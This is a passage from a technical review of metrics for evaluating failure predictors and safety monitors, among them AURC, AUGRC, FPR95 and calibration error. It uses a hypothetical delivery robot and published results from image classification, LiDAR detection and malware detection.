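| B's failures | 200 | 0.114 | 0.108 |

Each area is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights, divided by 10,000. The two metrics' weights hardly differ for failures with low confidence, so nearly all of the difference between AURC and AUGRC comes from the first row. The 20 outputs in that row are 0.2 percent of the total, but they account for 99 percent of A's AURC and more than 92 percent of its AUGRC, so confident failures strongly affect AUGRC too.

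About two thirds of A's AURC comes from coverages below 10 percent, at which the robot would brake in more than nine situations out of ten. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, argue that such low coverages don't matter in applications, and measure the excess area only from the point where coverage equals accuracy up to full coverage. This can change how models compare. Two image classifiers with almost the same accuracy had excess AURCs of 0.025 and 0.042 over the full range, but 0.0065 and 0.0064 over the restricted one.

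For the delivery robot, the restricted range runs from 98 to 100 percent coverage. A's excess area in that range is about a hundredth of B's. But B catches every failure only at a coverage of 88.2 percent or less, which is outside the range. The choice of range determines whether A or B scores better, so it should be based on how often the robot can acceptably stop.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives the same warning about less extreme coverages. A rule that does better between 50 and 70 percent coverage can have the better area even if it does worse at 80 percent and misses more of the critical cases there.

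### Judging the perception system and its confidence score together

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because it accounts for both preventing and detecting failures, not because of how it treats confident failures. They argue that what matters in use is how many wrong outputs go unnoticed. A designer can reduce that number by preventing failures or by detecting them, but a method that improves detection may hurt prevention. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC shows this trade-off but doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. AURC combines the two with a fixed weighting.

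In the earlier variation on the delivery robot, 800 obvious new failures raised A's AUROC. AURC correctly gets worse, from 0.0145 to 0.0194, and AUGRC more than triples, from 0.0022 to 0.0068. Excess AURC falls slightly, from 0.0143 to 0.0142, because the new failures raise the minimum that it subtracts by slightly more than they raise AURC.

Jaeger and colleagues also wanted tests to include many realistic causes of failure, such as blurred images, unfamiliar subtypes of known objects and entirely new objects. They wanted the tests to count the classifier's actual errors. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data, often claim to prevent failures but score a method on whether it spots unusual images. A method is then penalised for accepting an unusual image that the classifier got right. When the team tested methods from the separate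 research fields on the same terms, the classifier's highest class probability, one of the simplest methods, performed best overall.

Risk-coverage curves also work when errors come in degrees, as they do for a robot that marks which pixels of an image are free ground. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer et al., 2024) applies them to outlining organs and tumours in scans, replacing the count of failures with a continuous risk, such as 1 minus the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. AUROC needs a cutoff to define which outlines are failures.

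In one example, four scans with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72 are correctly ranked from most to least confident. Swapping the first two changes the rank correlation between confidence and risk by the same amount as swapping the last two, although the first swap puts a much worse outline at the top. AURC rises by 0.1 for the first swap but by less than 0.002 for the second.

### Five requirements and a benchmark

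Traub and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jaeger's, agree that one number should cover both prevention and detection, but they reject AURC as that number. They set five requirements for a measure that summarizes performance over all thresholds.

- It responds to the classifier's accuracy and to how well the scores rank its failures.
- If either of these improves and the other stays fixed, the measure improves.
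- Its ranking part has a plain meaning, like AUROC's share of pairs in the right order.
- It works with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
- It works with any measure of error, including errors that come in degrees.

In their assessment, AUROC fails the first, second and fifth requirements, AURC fails the second and third, and AUGRC meets all five. A and B illustrate how AURC fails the second. If B flagged 2,000 correct outputs instead of 980, its AUROC would drop to 0.80, which is worse than A's at the same accuracy. Its AURC of 0.0047 would still be only a third of A's, so AURC would rank B above A.

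This objection is weaker than it looks, because it depends on measuring ranking quality by AUROC. Correcting any single output lowers AURC, and so does moving a failure further down the order of acceptance. AURC and AUROC differ only in how much weight they give each correction. Someone who thinks a failure at the very top of the ranking is much worse than one in the middle has no reason to accept the second requirement in this form.

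They compared 13 confidence scores on 6 image datasets, ranking the scores by AURC and by AUGRC across 500 resampled test sets. On 5 of the 6 datasets, the top three scores under AUGRC differed from the top three under AURC. Significance tests found both sets of rankings stable, so the differences are unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test images.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a method called DeepGamblers was more accurate than a rival based on repeated randomized predictions, and it also ranked its failures better. AURC still favoured the rival, because four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors were very confident and caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of about 27 percent. The most confident failures of both methods were mostly on pictures that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Because AURC depends so heavily on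 a few cases, it is also sensitive to labelling mistakes. Robot data contains such mistakes too, including the unlabelled distant vehicles in Keser and Knoll's driving images.

### The case for keeping AURC

Researchers still use AURC and excess AURC. Zhou and colleagues treat AURC as the leading measure for selective classifiers, and they summarise Traub and colleagues' objection without answering it. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested detectors of malicious Android apps. They considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC because it emphasises confident errors. An analyst reviews the apps that a detector is unsure about, so nobody checks its confident errors. Herzog and colleagues add that two detectors with equal AUROC can make different numbers of these errors, as A and B do.

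This is a good reason to count confident errors heavily, but it doesn't justify the particular weights, which come from averaging over coverages that nobody would use. In the deployment that Herzog and colleagues simulate, analysts review about 12 percent of the apps on average, so coverage is about 88 percent. The selective risk at that coverage would measure the errors among the unreviewed apps more directly than an area that gives most of its weight to far lower coverages. Their reply also doesn't address the problem of wrong labels. The choice of measure made little difference in their data, where the two measures ranked the detectors in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.91).

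Comparing classifiers by either area takes many labels. To find which of several classifiers is most accurate, testers need labels only for the cases on which the classifiers disagree. AUGRC also depends on where each shared error falls in each ranking, so testers need labels for the cases on which the classifiers agree too. In Kuboyama's tests with pretrained image classifiers, finding the confidence score with the lowest AUGRC took between 68 and 91 percent of 10,000 labels. For a robot, a person may have to review a recording to produce each label.

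For choosing among the delivery robot's predictors, AUGRC gives no information beyond AUROC, and AURC ranks B higher mostly because of thresholds at which the robot would hardly move. The curve is more useful than either area. It shows that B is better up to 88.4 percent coverage and A is better above that, so a designer who knows how many stops are acceptable can choose between them. Traub and colleagues recommend fixed thresholds for judging a particular application and reserve areas for developing methods, a use that a later section examines.

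### What selective classification takes for granted

Selective risk and generalized risk count only failures among accepted outputs. A rejected output affects the result only by lowering coverage, whether the rejection prevented a crash or interrupted a safe drive. This suits an image classifier whose doubtful cases go to a specialist who has time to review them. It suits a robot less well, because the robot has to stop at each rejection and stopping is sometimes dangerous.

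Older models of selective classification, which Zhou and colleagues mention, assign a penalty to abstaining. In the delivery robot example, where abstaining means stopping, A makes 180 stops and misses 20 failures at its natural threshold, while B makes 1,180 stops and misses none. Under these models, B's 1,000 extra stops are justified if the penalty for a missed failure is more than 50 times the penalty for a stop. Neither AURC nor AUGRC includes a penalty for abstaining.

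Low selective risk can also come from rejecting the cases that matter most. A delivery robot that raised an alarm at every pedestrian, for example, would have a very low selective risk because it would be scored only on the empty pavement in between. *Not Just How Much, But Where* describes a rule that hands over every example of the rare classes, which gives high accuracy on the rest but poor safety. Herzog and colleagues found that, at the thresholds they simulated, rejecting uncertain cases lowered most detectors' F1 score, a combination of precision and recall for malware, on the apps that remained. The score fell because rejection removed correct detections of malware faster than errors.

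Risk-coverage curves also count all accepted failures equally. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test of language models in which some errors are more serious than others, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and hence the same AURC and excess AURC, even if one makes more serious errors. For example, a robot that mistakes shadows for kerbs can have the same curve as one that overlooks cyclists.

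The usual formulation also assumes that test cases are independent draws from one source. Gogulapati's method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed selective risk relies on the same assumption, and Gogulapati makes no claim for data that have shifted since calibration. Such shifts occurred in the malware study, where every detector's F1 score trended downwards over 30 months despite monthly retraining.

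A robot's data violate the assumption within seconds, because each camera frame resembles the one before it. If A's 20 confident mistakes are consecutive frames of the same glass door, that one door accounts for 99 percent of its AURC. The robot's reactions also affect what it sees next, whereas a classifier's next case doesn't depend on whether it accepted or rejected the last one. A robot that brakes in front of a door keeps seeing the door, so one correct alarm can produce hundreds of rejected frames. Coverage then falls even though the robot has met only one difficult situation.

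## False-positive rate at fixed recall

The false-positive rate at fixed recall is measured at a single threshold, whereas AUROC, AURC and AUGRC average over thresholds, including many that no robot would use in operation. A tester decides what share of failures the predictor must catch, finds the threshold that achieves it, and reports the false-alarm rate at that threshold. The share is usually 95 percent, and papers call the result FPR95 or FPR at 95% TPR, where TPR (true-positive rate) is another name for recall.

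### From a chosen recall to a false-alarm rate

The tester starts with the threshold above every score and lowers it until the share of failures that raise an alarm reaches the target. This is the highest threshold that meets the target, so it has the fewest false alarms.

In the example with seven outputs, the failures have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. Catching two of the three gives a recall of only 67 percent, so the threshold must drop to 0.3 to reach 95 percent. Two of the four correct outputs, those at 0.8 and 0.4, then also raise alarms, so FPR95 is 50 percent. With only three failures, any recall target above two thirds requires catching all of them, so FPR95 here is the false-positive rate at 100 percent recall.

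For the delivery robot, 95 percent recall means catching 190 of 200 failures. To catch the 190th, predictor A's threshold must drop past all 9,800 correct outputs, so its FPR95 is 100 percent. Predictor B catches 190 failures with 980 false alarms, so its FPR95 is 10 percent. At 90 percent recall the order reverses, because A catches its 180 easy failures with no false alarms, while B's false-positive rate is still 10 percent.

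The result can jump like this because it depends on the score of one failure. AUROC reflects the average false-alarm rate over thresholds set at every failure's score, whereas FPR95 uses only the threshold at the 190th of the 200 failures. A's 180 perfect scores therefore do not lower its false-alarm rate at 95 percent recall, and the glass doors have no effect on the rate at 90 percent.

### Where 95 percent comes from

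Fixing recall at 95 percent is a convention that researchers inherited from one another. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) already listed FPR at 95% TPR among the established metrics for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that most papers in that field report performance at a fixed threshold, typically at 95 percent and sometimes at 80. Sharing a number lets researchers compare new results with older ones, which is a good reason to keep it in research, but it has no bearing on how many failures a robot can safely miss.

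A safety requirement would more naturally limit missed failures per situation, kilometre or hour. Suppose at most a share *m* of all situations may end in a missed failure. With base rate *b* and recall *r*, the missed failures are a share (1 − *r*)*b* of all situations, so

*r* ≥ 1 − *m* ÷ *b*.

If the delivery robot is allowed to miss one failure per 10,000 situations, it needs a recall of 99.5 percent when 200 of those situations are failures, 95 percent when 20 are, and 50 percent when 2 are. A fixed target of 95 percent is therefore right only if the failure rate happens to be 20 in 10,000.

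### Two opposite meanings of FPR95

So far, failures have been the positive class. Many papers instead treat correct outputs as the positive class, which changes what FPR95 measures. At a true-positive rate of 95 percent, the robot then accepts 95 percent of the correct outputs and raises false alarms on the other 5 percent. A false positive is now a failure that the robot accepts, so FPR95 is the missed-failure rate at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

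| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate at 95% recall | 100% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate at 90% recall | 0% | 10% |
| Missed-failure rate at 5% false alarms | 10% | 100% |
| Missed-failure rate at 10% false alarms | 10% | 0% |

FPR95 can refer to either the 95% recall row or the 5% false alarms row, and the two rows favour opposite predictors. At 5% false alarms, B has flagged 490 correct outputs and no failures. As with fixed recall, changing the fixed false-alarm rate by five percentage points reverses the order of the predictors.

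Papers on failure prediction differ in whether they treat correct outputs or failures as positive. Zhu and colleagues treat correct outputs as positive, as does *Average of Pruning* (2023) when it measures the detection of misclassified images, so FPR95 in both papers is a missed-failure rate. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) treats failures as positive and avoids the ambiguity by using the term "false alarm rate". *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) reports FPR95 without naming the positive class. It probably follows Zhu and colleagues' convention, because its simplest baseline scores 67.5 percent and they report 65.7 percent for the same type of network and set of images.

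Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, treat correct outputs as positive and fix the true-positive rate at 80 percent. The false-positive rate is then the percentage of errors missed at a 20 percent false-alarm rate. Even at that false-alarm rate, which they consider reasonable, the nine confidence scores they tested missed many errors on most of their six sets of medical images. For the delivery robot, a 20 percent false-alarm rate would mean 1,960 needless stops in 10,000 situations.

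Research on out-of-distribution detection has the same split. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* treats familiar inputs as positive, whereas *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats unfamiliar ones as positive, following the work it compares itself with. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts as familiar, but then describes it as a measure of false alarms, even though accepting an unfamiliar input means failing to raise an alarm. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that some papers never state which class is positive, and that FPR95 values computed under different conventions measure different things.

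Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complain that papers that cite one another switch between the two conventions. They report both for networks that recognise boats and buoys for an autonomous vessel. At 5 percent false alarms, their best method lowered the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 54.7 to 30.6 percent, a relative improvement of 44 percent, which is the figure the abstract quotes. The false-alarm rate at 95 percent recall fell less, from 48.6 to 39.4 percent, a relative improvement of 19 percent.

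The choice can change which test looks harder. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the same method accepted 32 percent of unfamiliar photographs of places and 24 percent of those of textures. But catching 95 percent of the places produced a false-alarm rate of 25 percent, compared with 32 percent for catching 95 percent of the textures.

Either convention can also rank classifiers differently from AUROC. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found that training a network with mixup, which blends pairs of images, lowered its AUROC for failure prediction from 90.1 to 86.2 percent but improved its missed-failure rate at 5 percent false alarms from 43.3 to 40.7 percent. Two other networks showed the same pattern, with smaller improvements in the missed-failure rate. The improvements are slight, and mixup also made the classifiers slightly more accurate, so the sets of failures being compared were not quite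 the same.

Both conventions are valid. A designer who must limit missed failures needs the false-alarm rate at fixed recall, while one who must limit needless stops needs the missed-failure rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Writing out these names would prevent confusion between the two metrics.

### Missed objects in laser scans

Yatbaz and colleagues show how high recall can raise the false-positive rate in driving. They monitored CenterPoint, a network that finds road users in scans from LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. A scan counted as a failure if CenterPoint missed any labelled road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A road user counted as found only if there was a detection of the right kind within 3 metres.

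The monitor takes simple statistics of CenterPoint's internal activity, such as averages and maxima, over the four latest scans, and a small network turns these into a failure probability. It doesn't use the finished detections. The test set had 6,019 scans from 150 short drives, and 918 of the scans were failures. The best version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.704. The rates below are averages over three training runs, and the counts are calculated from those averages.

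| Target recall | False-alarm rate | Failures caught, of 918 | False alarms, of 5,101 | Extra false alarms per extra failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,220 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 735 | 2,560 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 827 | 3,270 | 7.8 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 873 | 3,870 | 13 |
| 99% | 91.9–94.6% | 909 | 4,690–4,830 | 22–26 |

The bottom row gives the range over all the versions they tested, because none was much better than the others at 99 percent.

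At 95 percent recall, the monitor flags about three quarters of the scans in which CenterPoint missed nothing. About 18 percent of its alarms are correct, compared with 15 percent if it flagged scans at random. A car that braked at every alarm would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor as one source of evidence among several, not as an alarm on its own. A later section covers how much of this result already follows from an AUROC of 0.704.

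Any one row would be misleading on its own, since the monitor looks useful at 50 percent recall and worthless at 99 percent. Together, the rows also show how quickly false alarms increase with recall. Each of the first 459 failures caught adds fewer than three false alarms, but each one caught between 90 and 95 percent recall adds thirteen. A designer who knows the required recall can look up how many false alarms to expect, and one who doesn't can see where further recall stops being worth the extra false alarms.

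Comparing monitors across a range of recall targets is also more reliable than comparing them at one. The best version had the lowest false-alarm rate at every target from 70 to 97 percent, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing 95 percent. A matched version that used only the latest scan had an AUROC of 0.686 and false-alarm rates of 53.5 percent at 80 percent recall and 81.8 percent at 95 percent recall. Using earlier scans therefore lowers the false-alarm rate over a wide range of targets, but not at 99 percent recall, where a strict safety requirement might well be set.

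In a version that used an additional layer of CenterPoint, varying the history from two to eight scans changed AUROC by at most 0.005, while the false-alarm rate at 95 percent recall ranged from 77.4 to 82.7 percent. Yatbaz and colleagues infer that a longer history helps mainly at high recall. The pattern is irregular, though, since four scans did worse than two and no better than one. With three training runs and a single test set, differences of a few percentage points at one recall may well be noise, so a single recall level is a weak basis for comparison.

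### Choosing the threshold without the test labels

Yatbaz and colleagues kept the test scans out of training and model selection, but they used the failure labels on those same scans to find the threshold for each target in the sweep. This is standard practice and describes the ROC curve correctly, but it overstates how well the monitor would perform on the road, where someone must set the threshold before the failures happen.

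*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) makes this objection for detectors of malicious files, where the false-positive rate is the fixed quantity. It calls the recall found in this way "an overfit measure", because it assumes that the right threshold is known in advance. The paper instead fixes the threshold beforehand and scores

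*C* = recall − max(actual false-positive rate − target, 0) ÷ target.

A detector with 90 percent recall and an actual false-positive rate of 0.11 percent scores 0.8 if the target was 0.1 percent, but −9.1 if it was 0.01 percent. A version for robots that must meet a recall requirement would similarly penalise a detector for missing more failures than permitted.

A threshold set on separate validation data gives slightly less recall than its target on average, even when new data follow the same distribution. Suppose the tester sets the threshold at the *k*-th highest score among *n* validation failures. These scores divide the scale into *n* + 1 gaps, and a new failure is equally likely to land in any of them. Since *k* of the gaps lie above the threshold, the average recall on new failures is *k* ÷ (*n* + 1). For a target of 95 percent, this is 190 ÷ 201, or 94.5 percent, with 200 validation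 failures and 19 ÷ 21, or 90.5 percent, with 20. Recall at any particular threshold can be above or below this average, which matters most when the target recall is high and there are few validation failures.

A change in the kind of failure can do far more damage. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the ODIN detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They set its threshold in two ways, then measured how many images it missed from three datasets the network was not trained on: Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects), LSUN (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers).

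| How the threshold was fixed | False-alarm rate | Missed, Tiny ImageNet | Missed, LSUN | Missed, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms on familiar images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| Equal error rates on a validation collection | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

The threshold in the bottom row caught 80.4 percent of the unfamiliar images in the validation collection and between 83.0 and 99.5 percent in the three test collections, so validation underestimated recall. With a different validation collection, it could easily have overestimated recall. A team that validated on Tiny ImageNet and aimed for 95 percent recall would have ended up with a threshold close to the one in the top row, which catches only about half of the house numbers.

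Benchmarks usually hide this problem by testing each collection of unfamiliar images separately. When unfamiliar images are the positive class, FPR95 uses a different threshold for each collection, although a deployed system has only one. If familiar images are the positive class instead, the threshold depends only on them and stays the same across collections. This fixes the false-alarm rate, which has a practical advantage because it requires only examples without failures, and a robot collects many of those. Fixing recall requires examples of future failures.

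Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using one threshold for all the test collections, tuned on familiar images or on separate validation data, and reporting both the false-alarm rate and the missed-failure rate. They also propose a measure of how much the choice of threshold matters. It is the average of the areas under the two curves that plot these rates against the threshold, so it is best when scores are close to 0 for familiar inputs and close to 1 for unfamiliar ones. But stretching or squeezing the scale of the scores changes this measure, even though the same pairs of error rates can still be achieved.

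Thresholds don't always carry over when the same monitor is retrained, either. When Yatbaz and colleagues tested their monitor at a fixed failure-probability threshold of 0.5, recall averaged 66.1 percent over the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, while AUROC varied by only 0.003. Each retrained monitor therefore needs a new threshold.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) compared ways of assembling the data used to choose a monitor's threshold. Monitors performed worse when their designers had no examples of the threat the monitor would face, which is the normal situation for a safety monitor. Adding examples of generic threats sometimes made performance even worse. The paper therefore casts doubt on whether earlier evaluations represent real use, whether they avoided thresholds or tuned them on data similar to the test set.

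## Calibration error of predicted failure probabilities

Choosing a threshold from a recall target requires labelled failures that resemble future ones. A designer can instead use predicted probabilities. If an output with a score of 0.01 really has a 1 percent chance of being a failure, the designer can decide whether the robot should brake by weighing the consequences of a missed failure against those of a needless stop. A predictor is calibrated if, among all outputs with a predicted failure probability of *p*, a share *p* are failures.

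Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer network. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. Their explanation is that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower its loss by making it more confident.

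### Expected calibration error

A test set rarely contains many outputs with exactly the same score, so testers sort the outputs into bins of similar scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed failure rates, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = the sum over all bins of (*n*ₖ ÷ *n*) × |*f*ₖ − *p*ₖ|.

Here *n* is the number of outputs, *n*ₖ the number in bin *k*, *f*ₖ the share of those that are failures, and *p*ₖ their mean predicted failure probability. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between *f*ₖ and *p*ₖ in any bin.

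Suppose the scores of the seven outputs from the ROC example are meant as probabilities. Two bins of equal width give the following.

| Bin | Outputs | Mean predicted probability | Share of failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The ECE is 3/7 × 0.133 = 0.057. With ten bins, each output falls in its own bin, and the same predictor's ECE is 0.371.

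Seven outputs are far too few, but the problem persists in larger samples. With many narrow bins, chance variation in the number of failures looks like miscalibration. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned estimate is biased and tends to be too high. With few wide bins, real miscalibration can be missed. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that predictions that are too high and too low can cancel within a bin and bring its gap close to zero.

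### Calibration and ranking come apart

Two percent of the delivery robot's outputs are failures, so a predictor that gives every output a failure probability of 2 percent has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned metrics can give good scores to this kind of collapse.

Squaring all the probabilities from a calibrated predictor doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays the same. But outputs that fail 10 percent of the time now have a predicted failure probability of 1 percent.

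The two properties also diverge in real data. When Gogulapati added a third signal to a combination of two, the ECE of the estimated error probabilities improved from 0.026 to 0.019, while AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881. The improvement in ECE was too small to mean much with so few errors in each bin, but the drop in AUROC was far larger than the sampling noise. According to Zhu and colleagues, methods that improve calibration can harm failure prediction because they often just match average confidence to accuracy, which can leave right and wrong outputs less separated.

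Some papers use "calibration" to mean ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures calibration mainly by the rank correlation between a robot's uncertainty and its success rate across tasks. That correlation can be perfect even if no uncertainty score is close to the true probability of failure.

### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures, the Brier score and log loss, each reward both qualities. With *y* = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)². Log loss is the average, over all predictions, of −ln *p* for failures and −ln(1 − *p*) for non-failures. Lower is better for both, and the expected value of each is lowest when *p* is the true probability.

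To see how the Brier score mixes the two qualities, group the outputs by predicted probability and let *f* be the share of failures in each group. Then

Brier score = average of (*p* − *f*)² + average of *f*(1 − *f*).

The first term measures calibration. The second measures how well the predictor separates failures from correct outputs, because it is small when each group consists almost entirely of one or the other.

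Predictors A and B can both be perfectly calibrated. A's 180 high-scoring outputs are all failures, so they get a failure probability of 100 percent. A's other 9,820 outputs include 20 failures, so they get 0.2 percent. B's 1,180 high-scoring outputs get 16.9 percent and the rest get zero.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, calibrated | 0 | 0.95 | 0.0020 | 0.014 |
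| B, calibrated | 0 | 0.95 | 0.0166 | 0.054 |
| 2% for every output | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |

Both AUROCs rise from 0.90 to 0.95 because the pairs that were in the wrong order are now ties. ECE can't distinguish a useful predictor from a useless one here, while the Brier score and log loss both rank A first.

The Brier score and log loss differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Zollo and Zemel (2025) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* that one output can add at most 1 to the sum used to calculate the Brier score, but log loss has no such limit. A failure with a predicted probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the log loss sum.

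Zollo and Zemel studied simulated robot arms and used the probabilities of the chosen movements as the confidence that a run would succeed. Averaging this confidence over all the steps so far improved the Brier score but generally made ECE worse. The averages separated failed runs from successful ones better, but they were also closer together. By the end of a run, even the lowest-confidence group had high confidence, although almost none of its runs succeeded.

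The Brier score combines calibration with how well a detector separates failures from successes, so it can't show which of the two is responsible for a result. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) finds that robot failure detectors with lower Brier scores tend to have higher AUROCs, and suggests that better calibration helps detection. But a detector that gets better at separating failures from successes will usually improve on both measures, even if its calibration hasn't changed.

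### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the designer trusts the probability *p* and has put a cost on a false alarm and on a missed failure (a later section discusses where such costs come from). If the robot brakes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. If it drives on, the expected cost is *p* × the cost of a miss. It should therefore brake when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

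If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the alarm threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The main practical benefit of calibration is that the designer can recalculate the threshold when the relative harm changes, without collecting new failures.

At a threshold of 0.001, the calibrated version of A brakes at every output, because even its low-scoring outputs have a 0.2 percent chance of failure. This causes 9,800 false alarms, but missing the 20 failures would do as much harm as 20,000 false alarms. B causes 980 false alarms and misses no failures, so it does a tenth as much harm as A, even though its Brier score and log loss are worse.

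The Brier score favours A because it is equivalent to averaging decision loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight. A has lower loss at all but the lowest thresholds, which contribute little to the average.

### An error that ECE barely registers

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a small ECE limits the loss from acting on wrong probabilities. If the losses from the two kinds of error are scaled to add up to 1, no reinterpretation of the scores could reduce the average loss by more than the ECE. This holds for the true ECE, defined without bins, which they show is very hard to estimate.

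The guarantee is weaker than it looks when missed failures are very harmful. Suppose that in a tenth of the delivery robot's situations, the predicted failure probability is just under the threshold of 0.001 but the actual failure rate is 0.01. The robot drives on in all of them, although failures are about ten times as frequent as predicted. If the other predictions are correct, the ECE is about 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.0009, which most papers would report as excellent calibration.

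In 10,000 situations, the robot would miss 10 failures in this group, which is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Braking in all 1,000 of the group's situations would have caused only 990 false alarms. The avoidable loss is therefore equivalent to about 9,000 false alarms, nearly one for every situation the robot meets. This agrees with the theorem, because 0.0009 is measured on a scale where a missed failure counts as almost 1 and a false alarm as about 0.001.

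Binning can hide even this small error. With 15 bins of equal width, the number Gogulapati used, the first bin runs from 0 to 0.067 and contains every prediction up to 67 times the threshold. Suppose the predicted probability in the other nine tenths of the situations is 0.002 but the failure rate is 0.001. The mean prediction and the failure rate in the bin are then both 0.0019, so the measured ECE is zero even though the robot brakes in the safer situations and drives on in the dangerous ones.

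The Brier score is even less sensitive. The wrong probabilities in the dangerous tenth raise it by 0.000008, less than 1 percent of what that group would contribute if its probabilities were right. The same errors raise the group's contribution to log loss by about 25 percent, so log loss is the best of the three metrics at detecting small probabilities that are wrong by a large factor.

A low calibration error may also reflect a low base rate of failures rather than good calibration (*TCE*, 2023). A predictor that gives every output a failure probability of zero misses every failure, yet its ECE equals the base rate. That is 0.02 for the delivery robot, and it would be 0.0002 if only 2 outputs in 10,000 were failures.

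### Adaptive bins

One remedy is to give each bin the same number of outputs. Nixon and colleagues recommend this because networks tend to make very confident predictions, so one or two equal-width bins usually determine most of the ECE. In their tests on one network, equal-count bins also made the ranking of recalibration methods depend less on the number of bins.

For the delivery robot, 15 equal-count bins would hold about 667 outputs each. The dangerous tenth would fill the first bin and half of the second, so the errors would no longer cancel. But this group would still add less than 0.001 to the ECE, which multiplies the group's share of the outputs by the absolute gap between predicted and observed failure rates, and both are small. Comparing the predicted and observed numbers of failures is more informative. Among the 1,000 outputs just under the threshold, the predicted probabilities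 add up to one failure, while the tester finds ten.

Nixon and colleagues also consider leaving out predictions below a small threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. This makes sense for a classifier with many classes, where tiny probabilities for irrelevant classes can dominate the result. For a failure predictor, it would discard the predictions that determine whether the robot brakes.

Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error, which needs no fixed bins. It is the largest difference between predicted and actual failures in any interval of predicted probabilities, as a share of all outputs. Binning cannot hide the dangerous tenth, because one of the intervals contains only that group. The avoidable loss is at most twice this error, provided that the alternative decision rules preserve the order of the scores. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) criticises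 that restriction, but it matters little here because an alarm threshold preserves the order.

The new measure is also easier to estimate. Halving its uncertainty takes about four times as much data, compared with eight times for the best binned version of ECE that the 2026 paper considers. However, the new measure is on the same scale as ECE, so it would also be only 0.0009 if the only error were in the dangerous tenth.

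### One-sided calibration and groups of conditions

ECE penalizes overestimates and underestimates of failure probability equally. On a robot, overestimates cause needless stops and underestimates cause missed failures. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a conservative calibration error, the largest amount by which the predicted probability of safety exceeds the actual frequency. If it is zero or negative, the monitor never overestimates safety. For the dangerous tenth, this error would be 0.009, ten times the group's contribution to ECE, because it isn't weighted by the group's size. It needs to be paired with a measure of false alarms, because a monitor that always predicts failure also never overestimates safety.

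Calibration over all outputs can also hide errors in particular conditions. Suppose that outputs with a predicted failure probability of 0.001 fail at a rate of 0.0005 by day and 0.0055 at night, and that a tenth of them occur at night. Their overall failure rate is 0.001, as predicted, but the rate at night is 5.5 times the prediction.

Nixon and colleagues saw the same effect across image classes. On CIFAR-10, a recalibration method reduced ECE from 0.024 to 0.007, but the average of the errors measured separately for each class fell only from 0.030 to 0.021. Multicalibration, a stricter standard from research on fairness, requires the probabilities to be calibrated within many groups at once. Testing this needs enough failures in each group, which is difficult when failures are rare.

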